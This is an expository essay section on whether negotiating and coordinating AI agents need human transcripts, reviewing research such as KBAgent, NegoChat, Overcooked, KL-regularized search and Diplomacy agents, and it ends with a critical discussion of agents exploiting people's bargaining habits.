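
Whether a behaviour counts as a fault depends on what the agent is for. Refusing a fair offer out of pride is a fault in an agent that negotiates for a client, but a simulation of people is inaccurate if it never does this. A coaching agent has to recognise common mistakes and know the better move, so it needs poor transcripts as much as good ones. The combinations below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and nobody has compared all of them in a single experiment.

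| Purpose | What to train on | Why | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting for a client against software | Model-written transcripts first, then practice for the client's computed payoff against models from several developers and rule-based partners | Human habits matter little when no human is present, and practice can continue for as long as the budget lasts | Gains against unfamiliar model families; refusal when no deal is worthwhile |
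| Acting for a client against people | Human transcripts with good joint outcomes, skilled negotiators paired with ordinary people, then practice against a partner that imitates people | The agent needs better moves than most people make, but also a realistic idea of how people respond | Deals lost with real people; points for the client, with failures counted as zero |
| Simulating people | Unfiltered human transcripts, including insults, disconnections and failed talks, preferably with a base model | Filtering and assistant training remove the behaviour that the simulation should show | Whether offers, refusals and mistakes occur as often as they do among people |
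| Coaching | Ordinary transcripts with known values, each mistake paired with a better move from an expert or a calculation | Learners need to see what they missed and how they could have found it | Whether learners later reach better deals without the coach |

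## Why agents that deal with people still need human data

An agent that bargains with people can use human transcripts to copy the moves in them or to learn how people respond to a move. The danger raised in the inheritance argument comes from copying. A developer who discards the transcripts to avoid people's mistakes also loses the best evidence of how the agent's future partners will behave.

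### The best offer depends on who receives it

Suppose a proposer has to divide a pie, and people accept 10% of it 30% of the time and 40% of it 95% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, but they fit the general pattern of the ultimatum game experiments. If a refusal leaves both sides with nothing, the proposer's average share is

0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 after offering 10%, and 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 after offering 40%.

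An agent that had practised only against responders who care only about money would make the smaller offer of 10%, as standard theory predicts, and expect to keep 90% of the pie. With people, it would average 27%, less than half of what the larger offer earns. Offering 10% would be the better choice only if people accepted it more than 63% of the time. The agent can't work out from the rules whether they do, so it needs evidence about people.

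A person's mistakes can help or hurt an agent that expects perfect play, depending on whether the two are competing or cooperating. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent prepares for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it relies on the person to help it reach the best outcome, worth 8 points, but gets 1 when the person makes a mistake. Negotiation is partly competitive and partly cooperative. A person who accepts too little leaves more for the agent, but when a person refuses a reasonable deal, both sides lose the surplus. Methods that work in chess, where the agent can safely assume a perfect opponent, may therefore fail in bargaining.

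By this argument, the agent needs data on how people respond, but it doesn't need to make offers as people do. People's offers also contain information about responders, though. The average offer in ultimatum experiments is about 40%, which is close to the best choice in the example, so an agent that copied human proposers would do well without any model of the people it faced. Some of the generosity in a transcript is a sensible adjustment to the other person, and filtering it out as weakness makes the agent worse.

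### Agents built around people's limits

Sarit Kraus, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, has spent years testing negotiating agents on people. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) reviews this work, which began with an agent for a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain. The agent followed an equilibrium strategy of the kind Rubinstein derived for perfectly rational bargainers. People who negotiated with it became frustrated, and talks often ended without a deal, mainly because the agent never changed its offer.

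Kraus and her colleagues then made the agent more flexible. It could open by demanding more than it expected to get, accept somewhat less than the equilibrium deal, and treat threatening messages as a sign that the person might walk out. The revised agent scored higher than people in both roles, although the difference was statistically significant in only one. The two sides' combined score was also significantly higher than when two people negotiated, because the agent proposed only Pareto-optimal deals.

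KBAgent, which Oshrat, Lin and Kraus presented in 2009, uses human data more directly. It estimates from a database of past negotiations which proposals people will accept and which they are likely to make. It then ranks every possible deal by its worth to the agent or its appeal to the partner, whichever is lower, so a deal that is terrible for either side ranks low. As the deadline approaches, the agent moves down the list. In simulated talks over a job contract and an international tobacco treaty, KBAgent got significantly better results than people in both roles. The database was fairly small, which suggests that an agent doesn't need a huge corpus to learn what people will refuse.

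A three-player game shows that a little human data can be enough. Two service providers compete for one customer, and the players trade resources that let them move towards goals on a board. An equilibrium agent did worse than people as a provider because it assumed that customers with enough resources would always reach their goal, and human customers sometimes didn't. Kraus's team counted how often people reached the goal in the United States, Israel and China and gave the agent that probability. They also made it more cautious about risk. The new agent outperformed human providers in all three countries, but the team made both changes at once, so we can't tell how much the probability contributed.

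In the same game, however, the equilibrium agent that played the customer beat people in all three countries without adjustment. It asked for a lot and people accepted, which Kraus suggests was because the providers were competing and so agreed to demands they would have refused in two-person bargaining. An agent may therefore need less human data when its partners have rivals. It may also need less when a person makes just one choice with money at stake, since in one such game an agent that assumed people would maximise their earnings did as well as one with a learned model of their behaviour. Most negotiations involve many decisions and no rival bidder, and equilibrium agents did badly under those conditions.

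### Following people issue by issue

KBAgent used menus, and it had difficulty when Kraus's group gave it a chat window. It always proposed complete contracts, while people in a chat tended to settle the salary, then the job title, then the pension. Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues, in *NegoChat*, built an agent that follows people's order. A developer might instead want an agent to resist this habit, because taking issues one at a time reduces negotiators' joint gains.

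NegoChat's designers first had 16 pairs of people negotiate a job contract and recorded the order in which the pairs raised the six issues. NegoChat raises issues in that order, following Selten's aspiration adaptation theory. It also keeps an internal list of complete contracts that are good enough for itself and tolerable for its partner. Each time the two sides settle an issue, the agent drops the contracts that don't match. If none remains, it reopens the issue they settled last. This lets the person think about one issue at a time while the agent keeps track of complete contracts.

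A later version, described by Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues, in *NegoChat-A*, also makes use of anchoring. It opens with a complete offer that favours itself, and makes another if the conversation stalls. The researchers tested it against KBAgent with 126 Israeli participants, mostly students, who earned course credit for their scores. These averages include the talks that failed:

| Role of the agent | Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Minutes |
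|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidate | KBAgent | 410 | 362 | 16.7 |
| Job candidate | NegoChat-A | 464 | 333 | 10.4 |
| Employer | KBAgent | 356 | 314 | 20.7 |
| Employer | NegoChat-A | 407 | 332 | 15.9 |

NegoChat-A scored significantly higher than KBAgent in both roles and finished sooner. The evidence for the issue-by-issue method alone is weaker. The original NegoChat beat KBAgent significantly in a test with 46 people, but when the same researchers later compared 31 NegoChat sessions with KBAgent's, the difference was no longer significant. Adding the anchor raised the average score slightly, but not significantly. It seems safest to credit NegoChat-A's advantage to the combination of the issue-by-issue method and the anchor.

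The agent's human data didn't transfer well between populations. People in the United States raised the issues in the same order as people in Israel, but people in Egypt began with the job description and left working hours until last. Kraus reports that moving NegoChat to a new setting took a lot of time and effort. An agent tuned to one population may misjudge another, so the need for human data recurs when the population changes.

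### Agents that learned only from each other

Kraus's equilibrium agents came from theory. Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to test whether agents that learn by practice have the same trouble with people. Two cooks share a kitchen and earn points together by putting three onions in a pot, waiting, and serving the soup. The cooks have nothing to bargain over, so any failure must come from poor coordination rather than a conflict of interest.

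The researchers recorded about 16 pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained two imitation models on separate halves of the recordings. One model served as a practice partner, and the other stood in for an unfamiliar person at test time. The researchers compared the practice partner itself with agents that had practised with it, with copies of themselves, or with a population of similar agents.

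The agents that had practised only with each other did extremely well together, but with the simulated person they struggled to match even the agent that only imitated people. The agent that had practised with the human model did best, so the most useful method was to imitate people first and then learn the best reply to the imitation. The researchers repeated the test with 60 people, each playing with one agent. The agent trained with a human model did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two, and its overall advantage was significant. In some kitchens, it also did better with a person than two people did together.

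In one kitchen with two pots, the self-trained agents had learned to use only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent kept waiting at the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents moved as if everyone would circulate in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. These rules work between agents that share them. A negotiating agent could likewise learn a private convention, such as treating a repeated offer as final, which a person would have no reason to know.

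People coped with the self-trained agents better than the simulated person did, because they noticed an agent's habits and worked around them. A fixed model of people doesn't adapt this way, so simulations can make an awkward agent look worse than it is.

These results may owe more to variety than to human data, because an imitation model behaves more erratically than a trained agent and so exposes the learner to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since agents trained with a population of partners also met some variety and still failed. But *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives the explanation some support. Its best agent learned a deliberately varied set of conventions, and in the ring-shaped kitchen it did better with 25 people than an expert human partner did. The result only just reached statistical significance and comes from one kitchen,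 but it suggests that a wide enough range of artificial partners could replace some human data.

A small amount of human data can also leave an agent brittle. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that the agents Carroll and colleagues released, including the one trained with a human model, get stuck even in the simplest kitchen. If a person leaves plates on several counters, an agent may stand in a corner or pick up and put down the same onion. The recordings of about 16 pairs apparently covered too little of what people do.

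### Keeping an agent close to human play

A developer who wants an agent that plays better than people but remains compatible with them can reward it for its payoff and penalise it for straying from human behaviour. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give the general method. Let *h*(*y*) be the probability that people make move *y*, as estimated by an imitation model, and *u*(*y*) the agent's expected payoff from it. The agent chooses its own probabilities *p*(*y*) to maximise

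Σ *p*(*y*) *u*(*y*) − *λ* Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *h*(*y*)].

The last sum is the divergence between the agent's behaviour and people's. It is zero when they are identical, and *λ* sets how much the agent pays for each unit of divergence. If the partner's behaviour is fixed, the solution makes each *p*(*y*) proportional to

*h*(*y*) × exp(*u*(*y*) / *λ*).

This has the same form as the formula for assistant training, with the agent's payoff in place of raters' approval. In the example where 70% of transcripts end at 5–5 and 30% at 8–6, A earns 5 points from the even split and 8 from the trade. If B goes along with whichever A chooses, the results are:

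| *λ* | Chance that A makes the trade | A's average points |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (plain imitation) | 30% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 54% | 6.6 |
| 1 | 90% | 7.7 |
| Close to 0 (payoff only) | Almost 100% | 8.0 |

With *λ* at 3, for instance, the odds of the trade are 0.3/0.7 × e^(3/3), or about 1.16 to 1.

The penalty is useful when the agent's estimate of its payoff is wrong, though a developer looking only at this table would set *λ* to zero. In the earlier example of a simulated partner that was too agreeable, the agent expected 8.1 points from demanding a 9–3 deal and 7.6 from proposing 8–6, but the demand earned far less with people. With *λ* at zero, the agent always makes the demand. If people in the data make it 10% of the time and propose 8–6 the other 90%, an agent with *λ* at 1 makes it only about 15% of the time. People's reluctance to demand 9 points suggests that the demand works poorly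 with people, which the simulator did not show.

The method can also make an agent choose a good but rare move more often than people do. If only 1% of people traded a book for two balls, an agent with *λ* at 1 would do so 17% of the time. But if nobody in the data made the trade, *h* would be zero and the agent would not make it at any *λ*.

### From chess to Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues found that making an agent stronger can, up to a point, also make it more human-like. They took Maia, a chess model that imitates players of a given rating, and let it look ahead before moving while staying close to its original choices. For players rated about 1900, its accuracy in predicting their next move rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. A similar change to a model that imitates Go players raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but the planning versions also won more than 85% of their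 games against the versions that only imitate. Strong players think ahead, and a model that only copies their moves misses some of that planning.

Diplomacy is closer to negotiation. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, writing down their moves and revealing them at the same time. Nobody can win alone, so players need allies, but no agreement is binding. In the version without messages, players must still signal cooperation through their moves. Jacob and colleagues cite earlier work by Paquette and colleagues (2019), in which an agent first imitated people and then practised to improve its own score. Cooperation broke down, much as it did when negotiating agents trained for points conceded too little to close deals.

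Jacob and colleagues' agent considers up to 30 likely human moves for each player and searches for moves that do well against the other players' likely moves, with the penalty for straying from human play. They used much smaller values of *λ* than in the example above because the payoffs in their game are on a smaller scale. At a *λ* of 0.1, the agent predicted human moves as accurately as plain imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. At 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search with no penalty and predicted human moves more accurately. In mixed games among eight kinds of agents, it averaged 32.9% of the available score, compared with 31.3% for the best agent without the penalty and 7.9% for the imitator. An average player would get 14.3%. A small penalty for straying from human play therefore helped even when winning was the only aim. But every opponent was a program,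 and several had learned from human games.

The test with people came a year later, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Agents practised against themselves while a penalty kept them close to human play. Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, then played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both versions had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third in a rating that accounts for opponents' strength.

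*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent that infers from players' messages what they believe and intend, plans its moves, and then writes messages to support its plan. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. This is strong evidence that an agent can learn from people and still beat most of them at a game that depends on negotiation. It is weaker evidence that the agent negotiates well, since an agent can also win at Diplomacy by choosing better moves.

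### What people's messages add

Human conversations may offer more than style to an agent that already plans well. Li and colleagues found that the way people talk in Diplomacy is related to how well they do. They used a language model to label messages from human games for eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, reasoning and apologising. All eight were positively correlated with gaining territory in the same year, from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. A model given the tactics correctly predicted whether a player would gain territory about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple baseline.

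These correlations suggest that friendly remarks are part of how successful people play, so a developer should hesitate before removing them from the data as padding. The correlations don't show that the tactics worked, because a player whose position is improving has more units to discuss and more neighbours who want to talk, and longer messages contain more of every tactic.

Li and colleagues then had three language models write the next message at 1,000 points in human games. All three differed from people, particularly in how they shared personal thoughts and offered reassurance. A version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model R1 differed from people more than an ordinary Llama of the same size did, most of all in discussing moves and sharing information. The researchers concluded that training focused on mathematics and code may make a model worse at imitating human negotiators.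 But Magistral, a larger reasoning model, matched people most closely, so training for reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

### Similar scores from different behaviour

An agent can score well and still fit in poorly with people. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each game used chips of two, three or four colours, and each player started with ten of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while the other colours had private values between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns proposing swaps, such as three green chips for two red ones, and kept any increase in the value of their chips.

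The researchers replayed the same games with groups of language models and with groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for every combination of values the others might have, proposes the swap with the highest expected gain and revises the probabilities after each reply. These are the results as a share of the greatest gain possible:

| Players | Share of possible gain | Typical proposals |
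|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Ask for more chips than they give; others often refuse |
| People | 54–69% | Roughly as many chips given as received |
| GPT-4o | 54–69% | Give more chips than they ask for; others usually accept |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Give more chips than they ask for |

The range for people and GPT-4o covers both groups and all three versions of the game. In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% and GPT-4o achieved 62%, but GPT-4o reached its score by making generous offers to partners that were just as generous. The similar totals therefore don't show that the model could replace a human trader. The two language models date from May 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but any model could match people's results without behaving as they do.

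Each kind of player met only its own kind, so the Bayesian agents' lead does not show that human data are unnecessary. These agents assume that a partner accepts any swap that brings a gain, which is true of other Bayesian agents but often not of people. Suppose an agent offers a person two red chips for three green ones. Three green chips are worth $1.50, so the swap benefits anyone who values a red chip above 75 cents. A person who values it at 90 cents would gain 30 cents but refuses because giving three for two seems unfair. The agent concludes that the person values red chips at 75 cents or less, and it rules out the true value for the rest of the game. Its reasoning is correct but rests on a false assumption about people, which a model of how often people refuse lopsided swaps would correct.

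### People may treat an agent differently

An agent trained on transcripts of people negotiating with each other may also learn the wrong expectations about how people will treat it. In the ultimatum game, people accepted low offers more often when they believed a computer had made them. In Kwon and colleagues' study, participants bargained harder with agents than one would expect from the transcripts. Qian and colleagues point out that people who realise a model gives in easily may start to demand more, and that dealing with ruthless agents could weaken people's own habit of fairness.

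The best data for an agent that deals openly with people would therefore come from people who know they are dealing with an agent. NegoChat's participants did not know, so its results are limited evidence about an agent that has to identify itself. Such data also become outdated as people learn how agents behave. Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically collecting new games between people and the current agent and retraining the human model on them. A base language model might be a cheaper starting point, since base models predict people's choices in multi-round bargaining better than post-trained ones, but they too learned mostly from people writing to other people.

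### Using a model of people against them

An agent that can predict people's mistakes can also exploit them. For example, NegoChat-A's tactics included an anchor. When it played the job candidate and reached a deal, the human employer averaged 342 points, significantly fewer than the 378 that employers averaged with KBAgent.

Rosenfeld and colleagues reply that the agent's purpose was to maximise its own score, so this "should not be seen as a fault", and that future agents could aim for the two sides' combined score instead. The reply is reasonable if the agent is a hired negotiator, since people expect the other side's lawyer to work for the other side. It is less convincing if a company uses such an agent on thousands of customers who don't know what they are dealing with.

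Shea and Yu acknowledge that their negotiating method could be adapted to bully people, but they cite negotiation research showing that hardball tactics eventually give worse results to those who use them. That holds for tactics that people can see and punish. In the divided pie example, a model of how people respond leads the agent to offer them 40% instead of 10%, which protects them. Anchoring is different because people usually don't notice it. Suppose a seller's agent has learned that each extra dollar in its opening price adds 40 cents to the final price. By opening $25 higher, it can take another $10 from a buyer who still pays less than her limit and leaves satisfied. The employees in Anthropic's market hardly noticed when a weaker agent represented them, so people can't be relied on to detect and punish this kind of disadvantage.

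A stronger reply is to change what the agent tries to achieve. Shea and Yu's agent tries to make the smaller of the two parties' gains as large as possible, which in a price negotiation means splitting the surplus equally. They had it sell the same used car to 30 people instead of to GPT-4, and the average price was $13,032, close to the even split of $13,000. When GPT-4 was the seller, the average was $12,702, so the people exploited it, taking about 80% of the surplus. The true gap between the two averages was probably larger, because they left out conversations in which GPT-4 sold below its limit.

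Shea and Yu present this as a way to negotiate compatibly with people without collecting transcripts for each new task. The agent still relies on human data, though less visibly. It considers offers suggested by GPT-3.5, which learned from human text. It also assumes that people will refuse a deal that leaves them less than $100, an assumption the researchers based on experiments with human bargainers. A patient buyer could also exploit a fair agent, which offers on its last turn to sell for $100 above its limit. A buyer who knew this could wait and take most of the surplus.

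Discarding human data would not remove the danger of exploitation either. The small sellers that Tabacof and Joglekar trained by practice alone learned to open with one-sided contracts. An agent that negotiates with people often enough can discover their weaknesses by trial and error, and without records of human behaviour, others would find it harder to recognise what it was doing. The same records can help people defend themselves. Rosenfeld and colleagues built NegoChat partly so that people could practise negotiating, and someone who has practised against an agent that anchors may be quicker to counter an extreme opening with their own number.
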